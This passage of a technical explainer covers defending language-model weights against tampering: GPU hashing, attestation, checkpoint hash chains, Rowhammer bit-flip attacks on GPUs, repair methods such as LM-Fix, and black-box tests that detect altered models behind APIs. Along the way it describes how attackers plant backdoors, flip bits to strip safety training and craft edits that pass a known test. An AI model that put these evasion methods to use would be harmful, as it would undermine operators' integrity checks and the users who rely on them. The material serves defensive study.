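The largest figure is partly due to a slow baseline, because the processor in the tests could accelerate SHA-256 but not SHA3. SHA-256 is the more useful comparison for OMS users, since OMS gives it as its example. Some of the gain also comes from using a tree, which allows many blocks to be hashed at once. The baseline hashed the model in sequence, but its 64-core processor could also have hashed blocks in parallel with a tree.

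If the 26-second run was the one that Sentry made 269 times faster, the GPU finished it in about a tenth of a second, a rate of roughly 90 GB per second. At that rate, hashing a terabyte would take 11 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* assumes a link of 32 GB per second, which would take about 31 seconds to move the terabyte to the GPU, so hashing would no longer be the bottleneck. This is a long extrapolation, though, because the largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested would fit on one GPU several times over, while large language models often need many GPUs.

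The Intel Labs design is meant for those larger models. If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the program loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds the tree from the chunks' hashes. If the operator has split the model across several GPUs, each GPU hashes its own part. The paper claims that the design cuts the check for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible given Sentry's results. It also claims a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because it would require checking more than 1,000 GB per second, over ten times the rate inferred from Sentry's fastest result.

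Besides being faster, hashing on the GPU helps against a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, in which someone changes the weights after the main processor has checked them. Sample code in the Intel Labs paper still leaves a gap between checking and loading, because it reads a file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the model. An attacker who controls the disk could supply the approved file for the first read and an altered one for the second. A safer program would load the bytes it had just hashed.

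Sentry closes this gap by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory. By then the server has already opened the file, so any code hidden in a pickle file may already have run. The operator should either use a format that can't run code, such as SafeTensors, or check the file's ordinary hash first. Sentry also needs a reference hash that the publisher computed in the same way, because the root of its hash tree won't match a plain SHA-256 hash of the file.

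### Tying a key to the measured weights

So far, the server has been checking itself. An attacker who controls it could skip the check and report success. Attestation allows a separate machine to make the decision. For example, an operator could arrange that a server receives user requests only if it holds a certain private key, and that a key service releases this key only after the server has proved what it loaded:

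1. The server starts an isolated virtual machine. With Intel's TDX technology, the processor shields this machine from the hypervisor and records a hash of the software that it started.
2. The loading program inside the virtual machine hashes the weights, and the processor adds the result to its record.
3. The key service sends a new random number. The processor's attestation system signs a report that contains this number and the recorded hashes.
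4. The key service checks the signature, compares the hashes with its approved list, and sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

An altered checkpoint produces a different hash, so the server gets no key and no traffic. The random number stops an attacker from reusing a report made before the tampering. The same check could also control access to a key that decrypts the weights or to a sensitive tool. A mistake in the approved list can keep every restarted server out of service, so the operator has to guard and test that list carefully.

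The processor attests to the loading program, which in turn attests to the weights. A flaw in the program could therefore produce a genuine report about the wrong weights, so the operator has to approve the program as carefully as the checkpoint.

Extending this protection to the accelerator is harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as benefits of TDX Connect, a future Intel technology that links the protected virtual machine to a GPU. The design offered only the faster hashing on the hardware available when Intel Labs wrote the paper. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA already supports isolated computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and suggest combining this feature with Sentry.

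Attestation at load proves that a particular program found the approved weights when it hashed them. If someone alters the weights in accelerator memory a second later, the report is still genuine and the server still has its key. Making keys expire every hour wouldn't help if the processor signed the original measurement again. Only a new hash of the weights in use would reveal the change. According to Sharif, no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version, so users can't confirm which weights produced an answer.

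### Checkpoints during training

All of these checks need a fixed reference hash, which doesn't exist while the weights are changing in training. An attacker who alters the weights between two training steps can hide the change among billions of legitimate ones. Insiders are a concern because they may already have access. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

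A developer can still protect the checkpoints it saves during training. Each time it saves one, it makes a record containing the checkpoint's hash and the hash of the previous record. If someone later alters a checkpoint, its hash no longer matches its record. If they alter the record too, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, so they would have to rewrite every later record as well. The developer can send the latest record's hash to a log outside the training cluster, so that an attacker inside the cluster can't rebuild the chain without creating a mismatch with the log. This adds little overhead and needs no new technology.

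But the chain shows only that a checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer saved it. If an attacker altered the weights in memory before the save, the developer will have hashed and recorded the altered weights. To find that kind of tampering, someone has to repeat part of the training.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes how a verifier can check a model's weights by repeating the training and seeing whether it produces the same weights. This requires each training step to always return the same new weights when given the same current weights and batch of data. The starting weights, the settings and the order of the data then completely determine the final model. The developer records all of this in a hash tree, using hashes in place of the data itself, and signs the root.

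Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so Berghoff also proposes a partial version. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and includes them in the tree. The verifier randomly picks some transitions between neighbouring checkpoints and asks for the data used in each. The verifier then repeats those training steps from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. The developer must not know in advance which transitions the verifier will choose, because an attacker who knew could tamper only with the others.

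The weakness is in the arithmetic. If there are m transitions, the attacker has tampered with a of them and the verifier checks v, the chance of missing every altered one is:

P(missed) = (1 − a/m) · (1 − a/(m − 1)) · … · (1 − a/(m − v + 1)) ≈ e^(−av/m)

The approximation holds when v is small compared with m. In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of 2,500 transitions and the attacker has altered 5. The chance of missing all five is about 90%. To reduce it to 5%, the verifier would have to check about 1,130 transitions, or 45% of the run. If the attacker altered only one, a verifier checking 50 would miss it 98% of the time.

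Berghoff points out that an attacker could also understate the number of steps in a transition, recording an ordinary number when the real transition included many more steps and a large amount of poisoned data. A verifier could concentrate on transitions where the weights changed unusually quickly, but the attacker could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the jump. The only sure way to confirm the number of steps is to repeat the transition.

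Storage limits the method as well. If each checkpoint is 1 terabyte, 2,500 of them take up 2.5 petabytes. Many training methods also keep running averages for every weight, and the verifier needs these to continue from a checkpoint exactly as the original run did. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage, but each transition then covers more steps, which gives an attacker more room to tamper within a single transition.

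Reproducibility is probably the harder problem. Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. A rounding difference in a single weight changes the hash. The verifier could accept results that are close, but it would then have to compare the weights instead of their hashes and decide how much difference to allow. A careful attacker might stay within that limit.

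Developers can force some operations to run in a fixed order, which is often slower, but doing so across thousands of chips for months is much harder. Berghoff's method assumes that this problem is solved. Even then, a successful replay would confirm only that the developer trained on the recorded data. Berghoff leaves the search for poisoned examples in that data to other methods.

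## How are altered weights found and repaired in accelerator memory?

A hash computed at load time verifies only what the server loaded. The model may then stay in accelerator memory for weeks, and each answer depends on what that memory holds at the time. Cosmic rays or ageing hardware can flip bits in memory, and an attacker can flip them deliberately or, with enough access to the server, write new values. These changes don't affect the stored file, so checking it again won't reveal them.

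### What ECC corrects, detects and misses

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits beside the data. NVIDIA hasn't published the code its GPUs use, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from experiments that the RTX A6000, a workstation card, keeps one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

The data and its check bits together form a codeword. In this type of code, any two valid codewords differ in at least four bits, and the outcome depends on how many bits flip:

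- One flip leaves the memory one bit away from the right codeword and at least three away from any other, so the hardware restores the right one.
- Two flips can leave it equally far from several valid codewords. The hardware detects the error but can't tell which codeword to restore.
- Three flips can leave it one bit away from a wrong codeword. The hardware then changes a fourth bit, which completes the wrong codeword, and records a successful correction.

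Lin and colleagues observed the last of these on the A6000. The card could also miss some double flips if it really has only eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data, because in theory a code needs nine to detect them all.

ECC gives no protection against an attacker who changes weights through ordinary software writes. The hardware computes new check bits whenever a program writes to memory, so the altered weights are stored as valid codewords.

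Some operators also run without ECC. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10%. ECC also takes up about 6.5% of the memory, and systems with the A6000 leave it off by default. The cloud provider that supplied three of the four vulnerable cards in the GPUThor tests did not let customers turn it on.

### How many bits can an attacker flip?

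Rowhammer attacks had affected ordinary computer memory for about a decade before anyone showed that they worked on a separate graphics card. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU, and some cloud services let several customers take turns using the same one.

GPUHammer was the first such attack, and it produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested on an A6000 with ECC off. The researchers tried four of those flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, and the damage depended mostly on which bit flipped. Two of the flips could hit a weight's highest exponent bit. In the worst of 50 attempts on each model, they reduced accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The other two changed low-order digits of a weight and had almost no effect on accuracy.

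Four more attacks followed in 2026. The table gives flips per gigabyte, as collected in the GPUThor paper. The GPUThor figures come from tests with ECC off and are scaled up from four banks on each card.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
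| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The number of bit flips varies a lot between cards. GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, but only 202 on the workstation card, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach use bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's memory is. This gives the attacker access to other programs' memory and eventually control of the whole machine. For model weights, this access matters more than the number of flips, because an attacker limited to Rowhammer can change only the bits that happen to flip, while one who controls the page tables can write any values anywhere in GPU memory, including a complete substitute model.

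GPUThor also made such attacks much faster. On an A6000 with ECC off, finding a flip in a useful part of a page table took less than a minute with GPUThor, compared with about 20 hours with GPUHammer's method.

The number of flips matters for ECC because defeating it takes more than one flip in the same block of memory. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single 16-byte blocks. The A5000 had 306 of the doubles and both triples. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, where the attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks.

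That is roughly one uncorrectable error per hour of attack. After each error, the driver stops every program on the card, which stays unusable until someone resets it. In a cloud, the reset can take about 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues estimate that a sustained attack would keep the machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day. ECC therefore turns most successful tampering with a model in memory into an outage. The reset clears the memory, so the server has to reload the weights, which also removes the change.

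But the card doesn't stop immediately, and programs on the GPU can use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. A large model can produce at most one token in that time, but Lin and colleagues were able to use a corrupted page table to take control of the host computer. With ECC on, this worked only when the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The silent corruption let them take control even with the IOMMU on.

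The card counts the errors that ECC corrects, so a sudden rise may warn the operator of an attack in progress. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the hardware recorded the triple flip as a successful correction.

### Are data-centre GPUs vulnerable too?

GPUThor worked only on cards with GDDR6 memory. Large language models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for which there is little evidence. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also failed on several other cards without HBM, some of them newer, including the A10, L4 and L40. Neither paper reports a test on an H100 or anything newer.

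This doesn't show that HBM is immune. Newer types of HBM have a further error-correcting code inside the memory chips, which can correct single flips before they are observed. The memory's built-in Rowhammer defence may also differ from the one these attacks were designed to evade. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 needed about 20,000 rapid accesses to a row before a neighbouring bit flipped. The lowest figure for the A6000 was about 12,300, so HBM2 looks only somewhat harder to disturb.

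No one has yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on data-centre GPUs. But the best result on the A6000 went from 16 flips per gigabyte to over 114,000 in about a year, so operators would be unwise to rely on this lasting. A cheaper precaution is to avoid sharing a GPU with strangers. GPUHammer also requires the attacker's data to be in the same memory bank as the victim's, which NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents by giving each customer a separate part of the memory.

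### Early methods of repair

Researchers proposed software defences against bit flips when most of the models they studied were image classifiers. One such defence, RADAR, divides the weights into groups and stores a short checksum for each. If a group no longer matches its checksum, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This erases correct weights along with the altered one, but losing a few hundred weights usually harms a network less than keeping a single enormous one.

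Language models have been a harder test. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) applied RADAR to several of them, with a two-bit checksum for each group of 512 weights. They took single bit flips known to wreck a model and added a second flip in the same group. This kept the checksum unchanged, so RADAR detected neither flip.

In another test, Liu and Chen flipped each bit at random with a probability of 0.0003, an average of 1.2 flips per group. About 70% of the groups would contain at least one flip. The models with RADAR failed in every trial, whereas the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4% of trials, so the repair did far more harm than the flips. Liu and Chen rightly add that this test was extreme, with up to 15.7 million flips per model, and does little to show how RADAR would handle a few flips.

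MILR, another early method for image-recognition networks, recovers the lost values instead of discarding them. A layer's output depends on its input and its weights, so a defender who knows the correct output for a given input can calculate the weights. The most complete repair method for language models uses the same algebra.

### LM-Fix

In *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the operator runs a fixed test input through the clean model before deployment and stores the values that the final layer produces just before the model picks a token. Later, the server runs the same input again and starts a repair if any value differs from the stored one. This requires the hardware and software to give identical values for identical input, which they don't always do.

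In its strictest mode, LM-Fix runs this test after the model writes each answer and before the user receives it. Chat services that normally show an answer as the model writes it would have to hold back the text until the test finished.

The group tested ten models, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each. The table shows four of the models, with the added running time in brackets.

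| Model | Flips detected, 1-token test | 200-token test | 1,000-token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 47.6% (0.5%) | 96.6% (7.7%) | 98.9% (28.9%) |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit | 34.8% (0.5%) | 99.8% (1.4%) | 99.9% (4.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 18.9% (0.5%) | 93.6% (4.0%) | 98.1% (17.0%) |
| Llama 2 13B, 16-bit | 24.3% (0.4%) | 91.1% (1.0%) | 97.7% (3.5%) |

A longer test exercises more of the weights but takes more time. The group recommends a test of 200 tokens. At that length, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of single-bit flips and added 1.0–7.7% to the running time. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of more than 94%, which is true of the average but not of five of the ten models. Detection approached 100% when several bits flipped at once. On Llama 3.2 3B, LM-Fix also detected and repaired every instance of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to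 make a model ignore its safety training.

Most of the undetected bit flips were in the lowest bits of a weight, and they did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text. This is more reassuring about random faults than about an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

After a mismatch, the repair goes through these steps:

1. Clear the processor's caches and run the test again. If the result is now right, the fault was in a cache and the weights are fine.
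2. Run the test input through the model and compare each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer.
3. Find the faulty columns. A layer's weights form a grid, and each output value depends on a single column of it, so a wrong output value identifies a column.
4. Rotate the grid by 90 degrees and repeat the comparison. The original rows are now columns, so this finds the faulty rows.
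5. Treat the weights where faulty rows and columns cross as unknowns, and solve a set of linear equations for their original values.

The last step is easiest to see with a single column of three weights, (3, 5, 2). With the test input (1, 2, 4), the correct output is:

1 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 21

The operator stores 21. A bit flip then changes the second weight from 5 to 13 (in binary, from 0101 to 1101), and the same test gives:

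1 × 3 + 2 × 13 + 4 × 2 = 37

The output is 16 too high. The second weight counts twice in the sum, so its error is 16 / 2 = 8, and its original value was 13 − 8 = 5.

This works only because steps 3 and 4 have already shown which weight changed. An error of 16 could also mean that the first weight was too high by 16 or the third by 4. If either or both of two weights in the column may have changed, the repair needs a second test. Suppose these are the first and second weights, with errors a and b. The first test gives a + 2b = 16. A second test input of (1, 1, 1) should give 10 but now gives 18, so a + b = 8. Together, these equations give b = 8 and a = 0, so the first weight is unchanged.

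Real weights are fractions, and computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so the equations might not give back exactly the original bits. LM-Fix avoids this by reading each weight's bits as a whole number. In bfloat16, for example, the bits of 0.5 become 16,128. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns the weight into 1.7 × 10³⁸ but raises the whole number only to 32,512. Subtracting the error, exactly 16,384, restores every bit.

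Each test gives one equation per column, so the number of stored tests limits how many unknowns the repair can solve for. Tahmasivand and colleagues store enough tests to restore up to 50 altered weights in each layer. If all 50 are in different rows and columns, every faulty column has 50 suspect weights, and solving for them takes 50 equations.

The stored results take up 1.9–5% as much memory as the model. This is roughly as expected, since a layer with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 weights per column, and 50 stored results per column come to 2.4% of that. Detection alone needs less than 1 KB.

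The paper reports that repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. Fast repair is most useful for small devices with an unreliable network connection and no local copy of the model. A data centre with spare servers could instead send requests to those while the affected server reloads.

LM-Fix can also run its test every few minutes instead of after each answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are safe because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but since GPUThor, defenders can no longer assume that an attack on unprotected GDDR6 cards takes that long.

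### Why repeating the same test doesn't help

Repeating LM-Fix's test does not raise its 93.6% detection rate, because each run passes the same input through the same weights and so misses the same flips. If each run had an independent chance of missing a flip, two runs would miss only 0.4%.

In the small example, suppose someone changes the weights from (3, 5, 2) to (5, 4, 2). The test input (1, 2, 4) then gives 5 + 8 + 8 = 21, which is still the correct output. The two errors cancel out, so the server cannot detect the change by repeating this test. The input (1, 1, 1) reveals it by giving 11 instead of 10.

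In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) criticise LM-Fix on these grounds. They point out that a single fixed input may not activate some neurons, and that an attacker could exploit this. An attacker who knew the test input could try changes on their own copy of the model and keep only those that left the result the same.

The operator could prepare many test inputs, keep them secret and pick one at random each time. Each needs less than 1 KB of reference data, so a thousand would take up less than a megabyte. The secrecy and random choice should make it much harder for an attacker to design a change that evades the test, but some changes will still be missed. On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the test from 200 to 1,000 tokens reduced the share of missed bit flips only from 6.4% to 1.9%, whereas five independent 200-token tests would have reduced it to about one in a million. The misses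 probably persist because rounding often erases a change in the lowest bit of a weight, whatever the input.

Hashing the weights in GPU memory would avoid this problem, because the hash depends on every bit. At the 90 GB per second inferred earlier from Sentry's fastest test, hashing 80 GB of weights would take just under a second. Doing this once a minute would use about 1.5% of the GPU's time, which is within the range of overhead that LM-Fix adds. That speed is a long extrapolation, and hashing can't detect faults in the arithmetic, as LM-Fix can. But periodic hashing seems better for detecting tampering with the weights themselves, and LM-Fix's repair method could still be used afterward.

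### Who protects the reference data?

A repair can damage correct weights if the stored values it relies on have been altered. In the example, suppose the only altered weight is in another column, where a bit flip starts a repair. If an attacker has also changed the stored 21 to 29, which takes a single bit flip, the correct output of 21 will appear too low by 8. The repair will then raise the second weight by 4, from 5 to 9, even though it was correct.

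The data for detection is small enough to keep on another machine or in protected memory, but the data for repair is larger and harder to move. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB with 16-bit weights, so it would need between 0.3 and 0.8 GB of repair data. If that data is in the same GPU memory as the model, the same attack can reach it. The program that checks the weights against the detection data also needs protection, because an attacker who can alter it can make it report a match every time.

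The operator can reduce the risk by hashing the repair data, signing the hash, and checking the data against it before each repair. After the repair, the operator should hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the approved reference for the loaded model. If the two match, the repair has worked. Rerunning LM-Fix's own test would be weaker evidence, because it could still miss the same kinds of changes.

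None of this helps if the attacker controls the whole server, which GPUBreach and GPUThor showed is possible on some workstation cards. As with checks at load time, the operator then needs a check that doesn't depend on that server's software.

### Finding the damage or limiting it

Karamat and colleagues propose BitFlipScope, which looks for the damaged part of a model once the operator knows or suspects the model is faulty. Language models consist of a stack of similar blocks, each of which adds to the values passing through it.

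If the operator has a clean copy, BitFlipScope runs both models on the same text and compares these values after each block. The values match until the first damaged block, then diverge. The method narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes the sets of weights there, and compares individual weights only in the sets whose hashes differ. In a model with 16 blocks, this cut comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. Copying the correct weights back fully restored accuracy in every test.

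Comparing every weight is often impractical, as Karamat and colleagues argue, because moving large models is slow. But an operator with a hash tree of the approved model could use it to find the altered parts and fetch only those. BitFlipScope's comparison is more useful if nobody made such a tree.

BitFlipScope's other mode needs no clean copy. It slightly strengthens or weakens each block's contribution in turn and measures how much the model's error changes. The error changes much more for a badly damaged block than for a healthy one. BitFlipScope then removes the damaged block's contribution completely.

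The group tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, after flipping one carefully chosen bit. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 61% to 3.2%, then recovered to 51% without the damaged block. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69% to 3.9%, then recovered to 56%. Removing the block could keep a device running until it can fetch a clean model, but nobody has approved the model without that block, so it isn't a verified version. The method also depends on damage large enough to stand out, so it would probably miss a backdoor that has almost no effect on ordinary text.

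Rotated Robustness, by Liu and Chen, changes the model in advance so that a flipped bit does less harm. It does not find or restore altered weights. Liu and Chen traced the worst single-bit failures to weights that multiply unusually large values. In one small model, most of the values entering a layer were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one was about 6. An error in a weight that multiplies this value has about 30 times as much effect on the output as the same error in a weight that multiplies 0.2.

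Their method spreads the large values out. If X is a layer's input, W its weights and Q a rotation, then:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator stores QᵀW in place of the original weights W, and the server applies the rotation Q to each input. Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so the layer's output is unchanged before rounding. In two dimensions, such a rotation turns (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24), which reduces the largest value by a factor of √2. Repeating this over more and more values reduces it by the same factor each time. If a layer has 4,096 inputs, twelve repetitions spread one large value over all of them and reduce it to 1/64 of its original size.

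Liu and Chen attacked eight models by flipping the most damaging bit at each step. They counted a model as broken when its perplexity passed 100, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Unprotected models broke after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, two of the smaller models broke after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six had not broken after all 100 flips. To reproduce one of the known single-bit failures in a rotated model, the attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits.

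On an H200 GPU, the rotation increased prompt-reading time by 5.2–14.1% and the time to generate each token by 0.5–9.8%. It increased storage by less than 0.6%. Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general, because a standard rotation designed for model compression worked about as well against targeted flips on the five largest models.

The protection covers only the main weight matrices, in 8-bit form. Liu and Chen exclude the scale factors that convert these weights back to fractional values, although they cite other work showing that attackers can target these factors. They also assume nobody alters the stored instructions for the rotation. They measured perplexity and accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, so the results show that the method helps preserve a model's general performance, but don't show whether it stops an attacker from planting a backdoor or weakening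 the model's refusals.

An operator could use Rotated Robustness to limit the damage from a bit flip until the next check, when a hash tree or BitFlipScope would locate the altered weights. The operator would have to sign the rotated weights separately, as with any converted model.

### A few flips or a different model?

In-place repair suits random faults and Rowhammer attacks that change a few bits, but not the larger edits an attacker can make with write access to the weights. Lazarus, the small backdoor edit described earlier, changes about 86,000 weights in a single layer, whereas LM-Fix can restore 50. BadEngram changes 32.8 million. If the attacker has retrained the model or swapped it for another, nearly every weight may be different.

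Storing more tests wouldn't solve this. If all the weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs have changed, each column has 4,096 unknowns and needs as many equations to repair. The stored results would then take up at least as much space as the weights. An operator with room for that would do better to keep a complete second copy, which can be restored without solving any equations.

Attempting a repair beyond its limit can also be dangerous. With more unknowns than equations, many sets of weights give the right test results, and the solver might choose the wrong one. The model would then pass LM-Fix's test with weights that nobody had approved. An operator should therefore stop the repair and reload the verified version if the search finds more than a handful of altered weights or the final hash doesn't match.

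A repair may not last, because Rowhammer exploits weak memory cells and restoring a weight doesn't strengthen its cell. An attacker who can still run programs on that GPU can flip the same bit again. LM-Fix alerts an administrator if flips recur. At that point, the operator should move the model to another card and find out who else has been using the first one.

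## Can tampering be detected from a model's outputs alone?

A company that rents access to a model through an API (an interface that takes requests and returns answers) cannot hash the weights itself. It could ask the provider for the hash, but a dishonest provider, or an attacker who controls the provider's servers, could report the hash of the approved file while running another. An outside auditor has the same problem, but both can still send the model questions and study the answers.

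How much users can learn about tampering from a model's outputs depends on what they can compare those outputs with. Someone who runs their own model on a rented cloud still has the original and can use it to prepare test questions. A customer of a closed model has only the answers they collected earlier, so they can detect a later change but can't tell whether someone had altered the model before then. Operators can also run such tests from a separate machine, without relying on the server's own software.

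### Inputs that react to small changes

He, Zhang and Lee (2018) developed an early method, *VerIDeep*, for networks that classify images. Suppose a network with weights W gives the output f(x; W) for an input x. If someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, the output changes by about:

f(x; W + ΔW) − f(x; W) ≈ (∂f/∂W) · ΔW

The derivative ∂f/∂W measures how strongly the output depends on each weight. The tester doesn't know ΔW in advance, so VerIDeep looks for inputs that make the derivative as large as possible overall:

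x* = argmax ‖∂f(x; W)/∂W‖²

For example, if the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its derivative with respect to w₁ is x₁. With x₁ = 3, raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. With x₁ = 0, changing w₁ doesn't change the output, so the tester can't detect the tampering.

VerIDeep starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels to increase the derivative of the model's output with respect to its weights. It keeps the image looking natural, because an attacker who recognised the test images could run them through the original model to avoid detection. Any one image leaves some neurons inactive, which hides changes to the weights they feed, so the method selects a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. The owner stores the original model's outputs for these images and later compares them with the outputs of the model in the cloud.

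On a face-recognition network with a planted backdoor, one VerIDeep image detected the tampering 94.1% of the time and two detected it 99.8% of the time, even though the tester saw only the name the network output. When another network's weights were reduced from 32-bit to 8-bit, one image detected the change only 50.3% of the time, but five detected it 99.1% of the time. Two ordinary images detected an attack on a traffic-sign network 10.6% of the time, while two VerIDeep images almost always detected it.

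Detection rates were above 99% with fewer than ten queries, but the networks were small and most of the changes were large. He et al. calculated the derivative only for the last layer, because every attack they knew of changed it. They also tried random changes to a one-layer network, and detected more than 95% of them when 1% of the weights had changed. The Lazarus backdoor changes a much smaller share, about 0.001% of a language model's weights.

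*TamperNN*, by Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), uses inputs near a decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Tampering usually moves the boundary a little, which can change the answer for an input right beside it but not for a typical image far away. One way to make such an input, which they call a marker, is to alter an ordinary image just enough to change its class. If each marker has an independent chance p of reacting to the tampering, the chance that at least one of s markers reacts is:

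1 − (1 − p)ˢ

For a 99% chance of detecting tampering, the tester needs 7 markers if the tampering changes the model's output on half of them, but 459 if it changes the output on only 1%. In tests on networks that read handwritten digits, any of four kinds of change altered the output on fewer than 2% of ordinary images, whereas compression altered it on up to 79% of markers near the model's decision boundary. *SDBF*, a later method for classifiers, is also based on the observation that inputs near the boundary detect tampering better than inputs chosen by derivative.

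Very small changes still went undetected. None of the 100 markers reacted to one slight compression that reduced accuracy by 0.02%. An even slighter compression left accuracy on the standard test images unchanged. A tester cannot distinguish between two models that give the same answer to every question in the test.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Both methods assume that an intact network always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, partly by design. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the server picks a token at random with probability:

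P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token, and at zero the server always picks that token.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because of the same rounding differences that make a training run hard to repeat exactly. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The scores for one user's question may therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. Different GPUs and software also produce small differences.

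A small numerical difference can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost tied. If their scores are 8.001 and 8.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers.

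Engineers can remove this variation with GPU routines that give the same result for any batch size, but only if the hardware and software also stay the same. An operator could do this on its own servers and compare answers exactly, which would also help with LM-Fix's test. An outside customer has to decide how much difference between answers to accept.

### Statistical tests for language models

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their test measures how much the two sets differ, then checks whether chance could explain a difference that large. In summer 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta published.

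The method is weaker against subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on smaller models with compressed weights, and the detection rate was usually below 20%. The method also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses partial substitution by ranking each API answer against many answers from a trusted copy. If the API's model matches the trusted copy, high, middle and low ranks should be equally common.

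Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These reveal more than the chosen token does. If a token's probability falls from 62% to 60%, the server will probably still choose it, but the number shows the change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly and ask for one token each time. They average each token's log-probability before and after a possible change, and calculate:

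S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. To see whether S is unusually large, the test repeatedly shuffles the samples into two random groups and counts how often those groups differ by at least as much.

This method detected a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example. It was less sensitive to fine-tuning through adapters, which is how Mada planted his backdoors. In a small Qwen model, one adapter step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, though a working backdoor would normally take many steps. Only 23% of the services the group reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

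In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement with B3IT, which applies the idea of a decision boundary to language models. B3IT looks for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different answers. If tampering raises one of the tied scores by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, a tester who used to see both tokens now sees almost only one.

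A model's owner can prepare more specialised prompts. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chooses prompts that are sensitive to changes in the weights and records every token that the intact model might produce at certain positions. Any other token at those positions raises an alarm. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also favours prompts that the original model answers consistently, which reduces false alarms, and checks whether a different temperature could explain the new answers.

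The table gives some results as AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | What the tester needs | Size of a check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
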